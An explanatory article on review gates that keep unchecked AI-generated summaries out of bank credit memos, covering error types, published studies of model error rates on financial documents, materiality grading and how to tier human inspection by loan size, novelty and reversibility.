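# Designing review gates that keep uninspected AI summaries out of credit memos

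## Credit memos, AI summaries and the point of review

A credit memo is the internal document a bank uses to decide whether to lend to a business. It describes the borrower, the proposed loan and the risks, and makes a recommendation to the people who approve the loan. Traditionally, a banker wrote it after reading the borrower's accounts, filings and contracts. Some banks now have language models read those documents first and produce text and figures for the memo. A review gate is a step in that process that keeps the model's output out of the memo until a named, competent person has compared it with the source documents and recorded a decision.

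### What the memo contains

*Auto-Generating Credit Memos with AI* (Modi, 2025), a post on the blog of the software vendor Arya.ai, lists the usual contents of a credit memo: the borrower's story, the purpose of the loan, financial figures and ratios, the collateral (assets the bank can claim if the borrower defaults), the main risks and what offsets them, and the recommendation. It also lists the covenants, which are promises the borrower makes in the loan agreement, such as keeping a ratio above a floor. Many memos follow the "5 Cs" of credit: character, capacity, capital, collateral and conditions. Much of the memo's arithmetic concerns capacity, the borrower's ability to repay.

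An invented borrower, a packaging manufacturer, asks its bank for a 12 million dollar term loan, a fixed sum repaid on a schedule. The company reports EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation) of 6.0 million dollars. An analyst calculates this by adding interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation back to net profit. The last two are yearly charges that spread the cost of past purchases over their useful life, depreciation for machines and buildings and amortisation for things like patents. Lenders use EBITDA as a rough measure of the cash a business earns before it pays its lenders, though it leaves out the cash spent on taxes and new machinery. Borrowers also argue for further "add-backs", costs they describe as one-off and want the bank to ignore. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) opens with a familiar credit committee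 scene in which someone asks whether the add-backs have become too creative.

The manufacturer's annual debt service, all the interest and principal it must pay in a year with the new loan included, comes to 4.0 million dollars. The debt service coverage ratio (DSCR) divides cash earnings by the interest and principal due in the same period. With EBITDA as the measure of cash earnings:

DSCR = EBITDA ÷ annual debt service = 6.0 ÷ 4.0 = 1.50

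The bank requires a ratio of at least 1.25. With debt service of 4.0 million, the borrower needs EBITDA of at least 5.0 million (1.25 × 4.0) to pass, so it has 1.0 million to spare. If the memo overstates EBITDA by more than that, the borrower will appear to pass the bank's test when it actually fails. That error would be material, meaning it could change the risk rating, the loan terms or the decision. Smaller errors can also be material, for instance where the interest rate depends on which band the ratio falls into.

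### Who relies on it

The relationship manager, the banker who deals with the client, usually prepares the memo. A credit risk manager challenges it, and a credit committee or a senior officer with lending authority approves the loan. The split follows maker-checker, the rule that the person who prepares an item may not approve it. Banks apply this rule well beyond lending.

Legal 500 says the memo's later readers include bank examiners, participant lenders (other institutions that take a share of the loan) and the workout officer, who takes over when a loan goes bad and works back through the file from the default. Banks also return to the memo at renewals and periodic reviews, according to Modi, so it has to withstand scrutiny long after approval.

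A single wrong figure can affect several later decisions. Suppose the manufacturer's true EBITDA is 4.8 million and the memo gives 6.0 million. The true DSCR is 1.20, below the floor, but the risk manager sees 1.50 and assigns a rating based on that. The committee approves a loan it might have refused or restructured. A participant lender relies on the same ratio when it buys a share. A year later the company earns 4.8 million again, and the reviewing officer, comparing it with the old memo, records a 20 percent fall in earnings when there was none. By then the wrong figure is in several documents, and correcting the memo alone won't fix them all.

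These readers would probably seldom go back to the accounts and notice a discrepancy. The memo exists so that a committee can decide without reading a borrower's annual report, and readers have little reason to check a precise figure in a finished document. This is inferred from how banks use the memo, not measured. A bank that logs access to its document store could easily measure it by counting how often anyone opens the borrower's accounts after the memo is final.

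### Where the models come in

*Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys uses of generative AI across finance. For commercial lending, it lists financial spreading, covenant extraction, industry research and memo drafting. Spreading is the clerical job of copying figures from a borrower's accounts into the bank's standard template so that analysts can compare years and companies. Models that handle images as well as text can do this from scanned statements. Covenant extraction means finding the promises in a loan agreement and restating them. Models can also summarise what management says about results, compare the borrower with its peers and organise the evidence on its capacity to repay.

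An AI summary here means any text or figures that a language model has produced from borrower documents for use in a credit memo, whether a table of five numbers or a page of prose. The relevant measure for review is the number of claims it contains. A claim is one statement that a person can check against a source, such as a figure, a date or a covenant term. "EBITDA was 6.0 million dollars" and "the agreement requires a DSCR of at least 1.25" are both claims. Checking the second means finding the clause and any amendment that changed it.

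Drafted narrative is harder to handle because it mixes claims with judgement. The sentence "earnings comfortably cover debt service, and management has a strong record" contains one checkable ratio and two opinions. Legal 500 argues that a good memo shows human judgement about why the deal makes sense and which risks matter. It also argues that a memo that reads like a machine summary, "accurate but uninflected", may carry little weight with a committee or an examiner. So the banker still has to supply an argument, even when every figure in the draft is right.

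The same article describes how banks tend to adopt these tools. A bank buys software for spreading financial statements. The software begins to flag how close a borrower is to breaching a covenant, then to draft memo language. Portfolio managers start to rely on its alerts, and risk ratings start to change with its output, without anyone updating the credit policy. This is a reason to attach the review rule to the memo rather than to a list of approved drafting tools. If the rule covers only the product bought to write memos, a paragraph from the spreading software enters the memo without review.

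### Two deployments

The largest recent example with public numbers is at DBS, Singapore's biggest bank. On 19 August 2026 (the date given in Lianhe Zaobao's *星展扩大代理式AI应用 信贷评估时间料缩短至少三成*), DBS announced that it was extending an "agentic" system to about 1,500 staff worldwide after a pilot with 150. Agentic here means the software carries out a sequence of steps by itself, whereas a chatbot answers one request at a time. The users are mainly relationship managers and credit risk managers. According to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*, the system performs more than 70 tasks and combines annual reports, industry research and internal records into a first draft of a credit memo, ready for review.

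DBS estimates that memos and related credit work take up to 40 percent of a relationship manager's time, and it aims to cut that time by at least 30 percent. Just meeting the target would save a manager up to 12 percent of their working time, or a little under five hours in a 40-hour week.

These figures come from the bank itself and measure speed, and the 30 percent is a target, not a result. Han Kwee Juan, DBS's head of institutional banking, said that the technology improves the quality of credit analysis at scale, but finews.asia reported no error rate for the drafts and no count of the corrections bankers made during the pilot. DBS's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, did give an accuracy figure for an earlier experiment with IBM's Watson, a tool for processing financial data and generating wealth-management advice. In a May 2026 interview with The Business Times, she recalled that it reached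 only about 80 percent accuracy and did not work out. A comparable figure for the memo agents would be far more useful to anyone designing a review step than the time saved.

The second, smaller case is ConnectOne, a New Jersey bank. Lucy (2026), in *How ConnectOne Bank uses AI to save time on admin work*, reported that the bank says an AI agent from nCino, which supplies software to banks, cut the time it spends on document-related tasks by 60 percent over three months. Again the number comes from the bank and measures time. It is hard to compare with DBS's 30 percent, which is a goal for credit memo work rather than a claimed result for document tasks.

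DBS keeps people in the process. Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own* quotes Nimish Panchmatia, the bank's chief data and transformation officer, as saying that the draft from its 70 to 80 agents is not ready for approval. The relationship manager uses a chat window to ask the system for its reasons and the evidence behind them. DBS also caps the number of steps in any chain of agents and runs checks between stages. Panchmatia said the bank is withholding autonomy because innovation in what agents can do is moving at "5x", while innovation in how to govern them is moving at "1x".

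This is a sensible arrangement, but questioning a draft differs from inspecting it. Inspection means comparing a summary's claims with their sources. A banker who asks the system why it put EBITDA at 6.0 million gets more generated text, perhaps with a page reference. The banker has inspected the claim only after opening the income statement and finding the number there, for the right company and the right year. The published descriptions also differ on who does the reviewing. In Computer Weekly it is the relationship manager, while in The Business Times it is a "credit manager" who makes the final call, and these are different jobs under maker-checker.

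Writing a credit memo used to require reading the sources, which was a safeguard even though nobody had designed it as one. Panchmatia described relationship managers spending days on a 120-page annual report, a sustainability report of similar length, the client's financials and industry analysis. When agents do the reading, the relationship manager can sign a memo without having opened any of these documents. The credit risk manager, who has always worked largely from the memo, then has no colleague who knows the accounts, even though the process still formally meets the maker-checker requirement. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it, makes the problem worse, though how strongly it affects trained reviewers is an empirical question with its own literature.

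### The gate and its alternatives

A review gate restores that reading as a deliberate, though usually narrower, step. The reviewer can confirm a figure on page 64 without reading all 120 pages. But a named person must inspect the summary, and the system must store an approval record showing who decided what, on which exact version, with which evidence and under which policy. The gate must also fail closed, meaning that it blocks the summary by default when a check or decision is missing. If the reviewer is on holiday, the summary waits or goes to someone else, even when the memo is due.

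Banks already look for errors in two other ways, both easy to mistake for a gate. One is monitoring memos that are already in use, for instance through an internal loan review some months after approval. This can find the manufacturer's wrong EBITDA, but only after the committee has relied on it and quite possibly after the bank has paid out the 12 million.

Sampling can happen before release, but it covers only some of the summaries. Suppose a bank's models produce 200 summaries a month and 10 of them contain a material error. A reviewer who inspects 20 at random and misses nothing will still catch only one of the ten on average. The other nine become escaped errors, which pass every check and enter the memo. A bank with a gate still needs sampling to estimate how often its models make errors, but sampling can't protect a loan whose summary nobody inspected. With a gate, a reviewer inspects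 every summary, though how closely the reviewer must check each claim can reasonably depend on what is at stake.

The whole pipeline, in order:

1. Source documents: the bank collects the borrower's accounts, filings and contracts and fixes the versions in use.
2. AI summary: the model extracts figures, summarises terms or drafts narrative from those documents.
3. Automated checks: software tests what it can, such as whether the ratios follow from the figures, and routes failures to a person or back to the model.
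4. Human inspection: a named reviewer compares claims with their sources and approves, corrects or rejects the summary.
5. Release to the memo: the system copies in only the exact version that the reviewer approved.
6. Credit approval: the committee or authorised officer decides on the loan.

The gate sits between steps 4 and 5 because, before release, a wrong number is in only one place and one person can correct it. If the committee verified the figures at step 6 instead, as it decides, the risk rating, the proposed covenants and the recommendation would already depend on them, and the committee would have the memo rather than the accounts.

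For the packaging manufacturer, the model might write that EBITDA was 6.0 million dollars, debt service 4.0 million and the DSCR 1.50. At step 3, software can confirm that 6.0 divided by 4.0 is 1.50, but this check would pass even if the 6.0 were wrong. At step 4, the reviewer opens the income statement, recalculates EBITDA from its line items, and checks the 4.0 million against the repayment schedules for the existing debt and the proposed loan.

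## How AI summaries of borrower documents go wrong

Whether a reviewer can find an error in an AI summary of a borrower's documents depends largely on the kind of error. Reviewers can catch some errors by reading the summary alone, because another line contradicts them. They can catch most errors only by opening the cited page, and some not even then, because the evidence against them is elsewhere in the borrower's file.

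### Nine kinds of error

The examples below concern the packaging manufacturer. The last column gives what a reviewer would normally have to open to find the error.

| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "The company has an unused 3 million dollar overdraft." No document mentions one. | The cited page, or the whole file if there is no citation |
| Wrong figure | The summary puts annual debt service at 3.4 million. The repayment schedules add up to 4.0 million. | The cited page |
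| Wrong unit or period | The summary presents nine months of EBITDA, 4.5 million, as the full year's. | The cited page |
| Right figure, wrong label | The summary calls EBITDA of 6.0 million "free cash flow", which is what remains after taxes and new machinery. | The cited page |
| Omission | One customer buys 45 percent of the output, and the summary leaves this out. | The rest of the file |
| Lost qualification | "The parent company guarantees the loan." The guarantee stops at 2 million. | The cited page, if the reviewer reads the whole clause |
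| Faulty inference | "New customers drove the 8 percent rise in sales." The company had raised its prices by 8 percent. | The cited page and often others |
| Stale source | The summary quotes a covenant from a 2023 loan agreement. A later amendment changed it. | The rest of the file |
| Citation that does not support the claim | The debt service figure cites a page that lists the directors. | The cited page |

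The last row counts as an error even when the claim is true. A reviewer who follows the citation and finds a list of directors can't confirm the figure, so they have to either find the right page or reject the claim.

The categories overlap, and researchers divide them differently. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test of language models on US company filings, separates invented numbers from invented comparisons and trends. Trends need particular care in lending because a sentence like "margins have improved steadily" can influence a rating without containing a number to check.

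Outright invention, the first row of the table, appears to be one of the less common errors. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) sorted 20,682 failures by twenty models. About 49 percent involved missing or partial information, 45 percent were failures of comprehension and 9 percent were fabrications, with some overlap. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) found a similar pattern. Two thirds of its 59 expert-confirmed entries were shifts in a numeric threshold or in the strength or logic of a recommendation, and 10 percent were fabricated attributions. Treatment guidelines differ from loan agreements, but both depend heavily on conditional thresholds. Reviewers will probably see a misstated covenant, such as 1.20 where the agreement requires 1.25, more often than an invented one.

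### What shows in the summary alone

In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a memo on Home Depot, the American retailer, from the company's documents for the last quarter of its 2024 financial year. The memo contains both visible and hidden errors. It gives net sales for the quarter of 39.7 billion dollars, but the same section gives sales of 52.8 billion for building materials, 51.8 billion for decor and 48.6 billion for hardlines, a total of 153.2 billion. The category figures are evidently for the full year, and a reader can see the problem without opening a filing. The memo also says that decor sales fell by 0.3 percent, then claims in the next sentence that no listed driver declined.

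The memo incorrectly states in three sections that Home Depot did not disclose its comparable sales growth, which excludes the effect of newly opened stores. The company's earnings release gives the figure as 0.8 percent. Nothing else in the memo would make a reader suspect the error.

A reviewer without the packaging manufacturer's accounts can still redo the division, query an EBITDA of 6.0 billion at a mid-sized factory business, or object when an opinion doesn't follow from the figures beside it. But internal consistency is weak evidence that the figures are correct. *LAVA* (2026), which concerns the automated auditing of financial documents, describes a pipeline that invented a number to make the arithmetic match a stated total, an error that a sum check would miss. In another case, a document had no start date, and the pipeline used the payment date instead.

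Asking the model again is unlikely to help much either. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) drew repeated responses to the same prompts and grouped them by meaning. On their set of financial summaries, the responses all had the same meaning in 99 percent of the cases where the model was wrong. The researchers, who work at the bank BNY, used synthetic texts full of easily confused names, so the share for real accounts could be lower. Even so, a reviewer shouldn't take a repeated answer as confirmation that it is correct.

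### Error rates in 1,440 investment memos

The Home Depot memo comes from a study of investment memos by Luo and colleagues, the closest published measurement to what a lender would want. They tested four systems: Codex running GPT-5.5, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and qwen3.8-flash. Each system wrote 360 memos, one for each of 30 listed companies in each of 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025. For each memo, the researchers supplied a fixed set of official documents, typically the quarterly or annual filing and the earnings release, and told the models to use nothing else. They asked for 900 to 1,200 words plus a table of key figures.

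Software then split the memos into 77,272 claims and sorted them by type. A second program looked for evidence in the same bundle. It looked up current figures in the company's reported numbers, recalculated growth rates and searched the text for causal statements. Before using any evidence, it compared the company, period, units, metric definition and accounting basis, so that it would not check a quarterly figure against an annual one. It then labelled each claim "verified", "partially verified", "unverified", "refuted" or "not applicable". "Unverified" means that the program could not settle a checkable claim from the evidence, and "refuted" means that matching evidence directly contradicted the claim. "Not applicable" mostly covers opinions and disclaimers.

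| System | Claims per memo | Refuted claims | Unverified claims | Memos with a refuted claim | Refuted claims per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 5.19% | 36.94% | 3.02 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 10.57% | 40.56% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 7.92% | 40.28% | 1.41 |
| qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 6.71% | 41.11% | 1.54 |

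So fewer than 2 percent of claims were refuted, yet roughly four memos in ten contained at least one of them. Most of this gap is arithmetic. If each of n claims were wrong independently with probability p, the chance of at least one wrong claim would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Claude Code, with p = 0.0128 and n = 49.8, the formula gives 47 percent, a little above the 41 percent in the table. For Codex it gives 68 percent, far above the actual 37, because Codex's errors cluster. Most of its memos had no refuted claim, but 25 had six or more. A reviewer who finds one wrong claim in a Codex memo therefore has good reason to look for others. Short summaries are less likely to contain an error. With ten claims each and an error rate of 1.2 percent, the same formula implies that about 11 percent of them would contain one.

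Wrong numbers made up 61 to 88 percent of each system's refuted claims. About a third of Codex's refuted claims falsely stated that a company had not disclosed something, as in the Home Depot example. The equivalent error in a credit memo would be reporting that a covenant or guarantee doesn't exist because the model failed to find it.

The true error rates are probably higher because the reported rates exclude unverified claims. A claim about something that happened after the reporting period is often labeled "unverified" because no sentence in the bundle contradicts it. The program marked Home Depot's three misplaced segment figures as "partially verified", so they are also missing from the refuted count. Human reviewers agreed with 188 of the 200 "refuted" labels they checked, so that label is fairly reliable. The paper still has blank placeholders for the audit results on "verified" claims,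 so the number of errors the program missed is unknown.

Credit work is also harder in some ways. Listed companies publish standardised filings, whereas a private manufacturer may send scanned accounts and a loan agreement with four amendments. A model writing an investment memo has some freedom to stick to headline figures, but a credit memo has to cover the covenants, even when they are awkwardly drafted. Luo and colleagues outline a loop that would return refuted claims to the model for revision, but they haven't tested it.

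### Harder questions and newer models

Vals AI's *CorpFin* tests models on documents closer to those a lender uses. It has 858 questions about 43 credit agreements, contracts that often run to more than 200 pages. Some questions ask for a single term, and others require a calculation or a definition from elsewhere in the contract. One asks whether the agreement uses unusual terms to define or adjust EBITDA. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 73 percent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both used in the memo study, scored 68 and 65 percent.

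The 27 percent error rate on CorpFin and the rate below 2 percent in the memos are compatible because the tasks differ. Experts chose the CorpFin questions, while the models writing memos largely chose which claims to make. A language model also graded the CorpFin answers, so some of the 27 percent may be grading error. When a bank's template requires an answer about a difficult clause, the CorpFin rate is probably the better guide.

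Models have improved over the long run, but a newer model sometimes scores below an older one. On CorpFin, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored only 46 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64 percent, but that was below the older GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly below Opus 4.6. Vals AI has since archived the test as saturated and no longer runs it on new releases. On Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, 927 questions modelled on entry-level analysts' work, no model had passed 58 percent when the company wrote up its results, even with partial credit. According to *finance agent v2* from LLM Reference, a third-party tracker, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 65.4 percent by mid-October 2026, though the two figures may not use the same scoring. The models in the memo study are therefore no longer the best available. Repeating the study with current ones might well find fewer errors, but a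 bank can't assume that upgrading its model has improved its summaries.

There is less evidence from systems in daily use. *K-FinHallu* (2026) includes a field test of a deployed financial question-answering service in which assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 responses as errors, including answers based on outdated documents. Experts examined 434 of the flagged responses and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. If the 434 were typical of all 960, about 21.9 percent of the 2,265 responses would contain a hallucination.

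An earlier and much smaller test, *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers drawn from documents for reporting tasks. The rate was 40 percent each for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 percent for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers. These percentages are rough because each tool gave only 10 to 15 answers. They are also shares of answers, each of which may contain many claims, so they aren't comparable with the 1 to 2 percent in the memo study.

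### A reliability score for whole documents

Error rates leave out some of what makes a summary usable. Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, instead scores a whole output by whether a banker could defend it with the source documents in hand. The score has seven dimensions: factual accuracy, evidence traceability, numerical consistency, workflow completeness (whether the model did every part of the task), source discipline (whether it added anything unsupported), decision usefulness and reviewability. A judge gives each dimension a score s from 0 to 5, and the total is a weighted average:

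CM-LRS = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₇s₇, where the weights add up to 1

For high-stakes regulated work, Ahuja recommends a total of at least 4.0 with no single dimension below 3.

Ahuja used four language models as judges to score 104 outputs on five tasks, such as extracting the terms of a bond from its prospectus and writing a company profile. Outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.31, those from Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 4.30, those from GPT-5.5 averaged 4.09 and those from Llama 3.3 70B averaged 3.15. All four judges put Llama last but disagreed about the order of the other three. Two of the judges, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave almost unrelated rankings of the 20 combinations of model and task, with a correlation of 0.03.

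A lender can't use these scores to decide which model is ready for credit memos. No banker scored the outputs, and none of the five tasks was drafting. Ahuja also cut every document to 6,000 tokens, perhaps 4,500 words, so the test could not show whether a model would miss a covenant 90 pages in. Ahuja acknowledges that credit risk would need its own version of the score. The list of dimensions is more useful than the results because it prompts reviewers to check for omissions as well as wrong figures.

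### Right figures, wrong conclusion

Suppose that a fire destroyed one of the packaging manufacturer's warehouses two years ago, and that this year the insurer paid 1.2 million dollars. The company recorded the payment as other operating income. Its income statement has net profit of 2.1 million, interest of 1.0 million, taxes of 0.7 million, and depreciation and amortisation of 2.2 million. The model adds these up and divides by debt service:

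EBITDA = 2.1 + 1.0 + 0.7 + 2.2 = 6.0

DSCR = 6.0 ÷ 4.0 = 1.50

It then writes that recurring earnings cover debt service 1.50 times, comfortably above the required 1.25. But a note on page 88 of the accounts explains that other operating income includes the insurance payment. The company won't receive that money again, so it can't help to service a loan over the coming years. Without it:

EBITDA = 6.0 − 1.2 = 4.8

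DSCR = 4.8 ÷ 4.0 = 1.20

The borrower now fails the bank's test, although every number in the summary matched the accounts and the sums were right. A reviewer who rebuilt EBITDA from the income statement's line items would get 6.0 again, and a program like the one Luo and colleagues built would probably mark the figures as verified. The only false word is "recurring". If the model had left it out, the summary would still have omitted a fact but would have made no false claim.

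The correction also takes judgement. If the company had also spent 0.5 million this year on clearing the site, an analyst would add back that one-off cost, giving 5.3 million and a passing ratio of 1.325. If the insurer had paid for lost sales instead of a building, part of the money would replace ordinary earnings. A banker can make these arguments only after learning of the payment.

Matthew Shaffer and Charles Wang describe a similar problem in *Scaling Core Earnings Measurement With Large Language Models*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They gave GPT-4o companies' annual reports and asked for "core" earnings, meaning persistent profit from the main business without one-off items. With a definition and one simple set of instructions, the model made systematic errors. It typically adjusted for interest and depreciation, even though these costs recur every year. Shaffer and Wang suspect it was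 imitating the EBITDA calculations common in its training data. They spotted the errors because they teach the subject, but warned that the fluent analysis might seem authoritative to others.

GPT-4o's results improved when the work was split into three steps: list unusual costs, list unusual gains, then calculate. The second step should bring up an insurance payment. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones may need less guidance.

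CM-LRS would catch the manufacturer's error only under some conditions. A judge who knew about page 88 might give the summary 0 for decision usefulness and 5 for everything else. The plain average would be 4.29, and the average using the weights Ahuja suggests for drafting would be exactly 4.0. Both meet the threshold, so only the rule against a low score on any single dimension would stop the summary. A judge who saw only the first 6,000 tokens of the accounts could give it full marks.

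### Grading errors by materiality

The size of an error is a poor guide to its importance. If the manufacturer's debt service were 3.0 million, removing the same insurance payment would lower the ratio from 2.00 to 1.60, and the loan would still pass. A reviewer therefore needs to follow each correction through to the decision:

1. Correct the claim from the source.
2. Recalculate every figure that depends on it, and reconsider every conclusion.
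3. Compare the results with the bank's limits, such as the DSCR floor, the rating bands and the bands that set the interest rate.
4. Grade the error by the most serious change that could follow.

Four grades are probably enough.

| Grade | What the correction could change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the bank makes the loan | Without the insurance payment, the DSCR falls from 1.50 to 1.20. |
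| Terms or rating | The risk rating, price, collateral or covenants | The parent's guarantee stops at 2 million, so the committee might ask for more collateral. |
| Factual | Nothing in this decision, but a later reader could rely on the error | EBITDA is 5.9 million instead of 6.0 million, and the DSCR of 1.475 stays in the same band. |
| Presentation | Only the wording or format | The summary writes 1.5 in one place and 1.50 in another. |

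The first two grades are material. If a reviewer can't settle a claim, perhaps because the borrower hasn't sent an amendment, the claim should carry the highest grade it could plausibly reach until the document arrives. The grades also distinguish trivial errors from central ones, which the memo study doesn't do, since Luo and colleagues count a memo as affected even if its one refuted claim is trivial.

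A bank that uses software to check AI summaries can't assume the worst errors will be the easiest to catch. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) tested how well a language model detected nine kinds of hallucination in answers about financial filings, and larger departures from the correct answer were harder for it to detect.

Small errors can also combine to change a credit decision. Suppose one error overstates the manufacturer's EBITDA by 0.6 million and another understates its debt service by 0.4 million. Correcting only the first gives coverage of 5.4 ÷ 4.0 = 1.35, and correcting only the second gives 6.0 ÷ 4.4 = 1.36, so each error would pass as immaterial. Correcting both gives 5.4 ÷ 4.4 = 1.23, which is below the floor. The reviewer should therefore apply all known corrections together before grading any of the errors.

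## Deciding what must be inspected, how closely and by whom

Inspecting an AI summary properly takes time, so a bank that generates hundreds a month has to decide whether people should inspect all of them or only a selection.

### Every summary or only some

The best argument for inspecting everything is that a bank can't tell in advance which summaries are wrong. Software that flags exceptions would probably have missed the packaging manufacturer's summary, because its figures matched the accounts. In the study by Luo and colleagues, faulty summaries affected four in ten memos, so they may be too common to treat as exceptions.

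Inspecting every summary also makes someone answerable for each one. According to Legal 500, a lender that lets AI contribute materially to a credit decision will eventually have to explain what the AI reviewed, what it ignored and where human judgement came in. A bank that inspects only one summary in ten can't explain the role of human judgement in the other nine.

The first reason to be selective about what reviewers inspect is that their attention is limited. A reviewer with twice as many summaries has half the time for each, and after a long run of correct ones may be tempted to approve the next without opening the file. Legal 500 describes a similar problem with AI alerts about existing borrowers, where managers start to treat serious warnings as background noise if the queue grows faster than the bank can review it. This observation comes from legal practice and isn't backed by measurements,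 but the kind of failure it describes is familiar.

Morgan (2025), in *How banks can avoid the dangers of AI slop*, offers card lending as a model. A bank could process every application automatically and have a person step in above certain risk thresholds or check a sample. Morgan, who works for the software vendor Pega, also reports that Santander in Brazil raised the accuracy of a system that reads long legal documents from about 66 percent to over 99 percent. The article doesn't explain what the bank counted, so this figure on its own doesn't justify inspecting fewer summaries. If 99 percent of claims are right and a summary contains 50 of them, about 40 percent of summaries will still contain an error, assuming the errors are independent.

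Card lending also differs from corporate lending because a card issuer makes thousands of small, similar decisions and learns fairly quickly how many went wrong. A corporate bank makes fewer, larger loans and may wait years to find out.

### What an hour of inspection buys

Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours to check 20 summaries, ten for large loans and ten for small ones. The large loans carry 90 percent of the money, and material errors are equally common in both groups. Assume the reviewer catches 30 percent of these errors with one hour per summary, 50 percent with two, 68 percent with three and 80 percent with four. These rates are invented, but they reflect a reasonable guess that a reviewer finds more errors in the first hour than in the fourth.

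| Plan | Hours per summary | Errors caught | Errors caught, weighted by loan size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal depth | 2 for all | 50% | 50% |
| Random half | 4 for ten chosen at random, 0 for the rest | 40% | 40% |
| Large loans only | 4 for large, 0 for small | 40% | 72% |
| Every summary, varied depth | 3 for large, 1 for small | 49% | 64% |

Random selection does worst because half the summaries miss the first hours of inspection, which are the most productive. Spending four hours on each of ten summaries flagged by an error detector beats spending two hours on each of the twenty if the flagged ten contain more than 62.5 percent of the errors (0.50 ÷ 0.80). Banks shouldn't count on having a detector that good, because models often repeat their wrong answers when asked again. At present, banks can predict where errors would be expensive much better than they can predict where the errors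 are.

That seems to favour inspecting only large loans, which scores 72 percent against 64 for the varied plan. On these assumptions, a bank interested only in the average loss would not inspect small loans. There are three reasons to accept the varied plan's lower score.

Errors in small loans may not be independent. If a model misreads the layout of a popular accounting package and takes nine months of earnings for a full year, it could make the same mistake in hundreds of files. The table treats each small loan separately, so it does not account for repeated errors. With no one inspecting small loans, the bank might not notice the problem until it lost money.

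The sorting can also go wrong. Loan size is easy to establish, but banks will want to sort by risk too, and some of what they know about risk may come from the summary itself. The summary that put the manufacturer's DSCR at 1.50 made the loan look safer than it was, so it would have gone uninspected under a rule that sent reviewers only the summaries for weak borrowers.

A bank also has to answer for the figures it relies on. Even a small loan is a large commitment for the business that takes it, and a bank that relies on an unchecked figure will find that hard to defend to the borrower or an examiner. Each bank has to judge how much this matters compared with eight percentage points. A bank that has promised to keep uninspected summaries out of its memos has to inspect the summaries for small loans too.

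### Setting the depth

Under the varied plan, the bank needs a rule for how closely to inspect each summary. It can use loan size, novelty and reversibility to set each summary's overall inspection tier, then use materiality to decide which claims the reviewer must check.

Novelty covers a new borrower, an unfamiliar industry or type of document, and a new version of the model. Past performance is of little use in judging any of these. Reversibility means how easily the bank could undo the result. The bank can correct a memo with almost no effort before the committee meets. Once it has paid out a seven-year loan, it generally has to wait for a breach of covenant or persuade the borrower to renegotiate. A credit line that comes up for renewal every year is easier to revisit.

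The limits in this table suit a hypothetical mid-sized bank. A real bank could take its limits from the amounts its officers may approve alone.

| Tier | When it applies | What the reviewer compares with the sources | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Total lending to the borrower above 5 million dollars, or anything novel, or a commitment of more than five years | Every claim. The reviewer also rebuilds the DSCR and reads all notes and amendments for omissions. | A senior credit officer outside the deal team |
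| Standard | 1 to 5 million, with nothing novel and a term of up to five years | Every claim that could change the rating, terms or decision, and one in five of the others. The reviewer also reads the notes on income and debt. | A credit analyst outside the deal team |
| Light | Below 1 million, with nothing novel and a review due within a year | The borrower's name, the period, EBITDA, debt service, covenants, collateral and guarantees. The reviewer also looks through the notes for one-off income. | A credit analyst outside the deal team |

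If two tiers could apply, the higher one should apply. Averaging the factors would let a small loan amount offset the fact that nobody at the bank had seen this kind of contract before. A small loan with a three-year term and no review due within the year therefore belongs in the standard tier. A summary with no claim that could be material, such as a general overview of the packaging industry, can drop one tier.

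The manufacturer's $12 million loan falls into the full tier. If the company later asks for $400,000 to buy forklifts, the summary for that request also falls into the full tier, because the size test uses total lending to the borrower. Otherwise a relationship manager could avoid a full inspection by splitting a request. The reviewer of the forklift loan can rely on the earlier inspection of the main loan agreement if the agreement hasn't been amended, but has to inspect the new accounts.

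The bank should set the tier using facts from the application and its own records. Figures in the AI summary can raise the tier, for instance when the DSCR is close to the floor, but should never lower it. If an inspector finds a material error during a light or standard inspection, the whole summary should move to the full tier, because errors can cluster, as Codex's did.

### What US supervisors ask for

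No US banking supervisor prescribes a table like this one. The most obvious place to look for one is the guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from relying on a faulty or misused model. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve calls the new text SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

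The definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets, so the guidance covers neither the language model that extracts the manufacturer's EBITDA nor the division that produces its DSCR. It would cover a statistical rating model that the bank feeds the ratio into, and a bank following the guidance would want to know where that model's inputs came from. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the rating model, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

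The exclusion doesn't exempt AI summaries from supervision. Legal 500 points out that general expectations about safe and sound lending, the bank's own credit policy and the 2023 guidance on outside suppliers may still apply.

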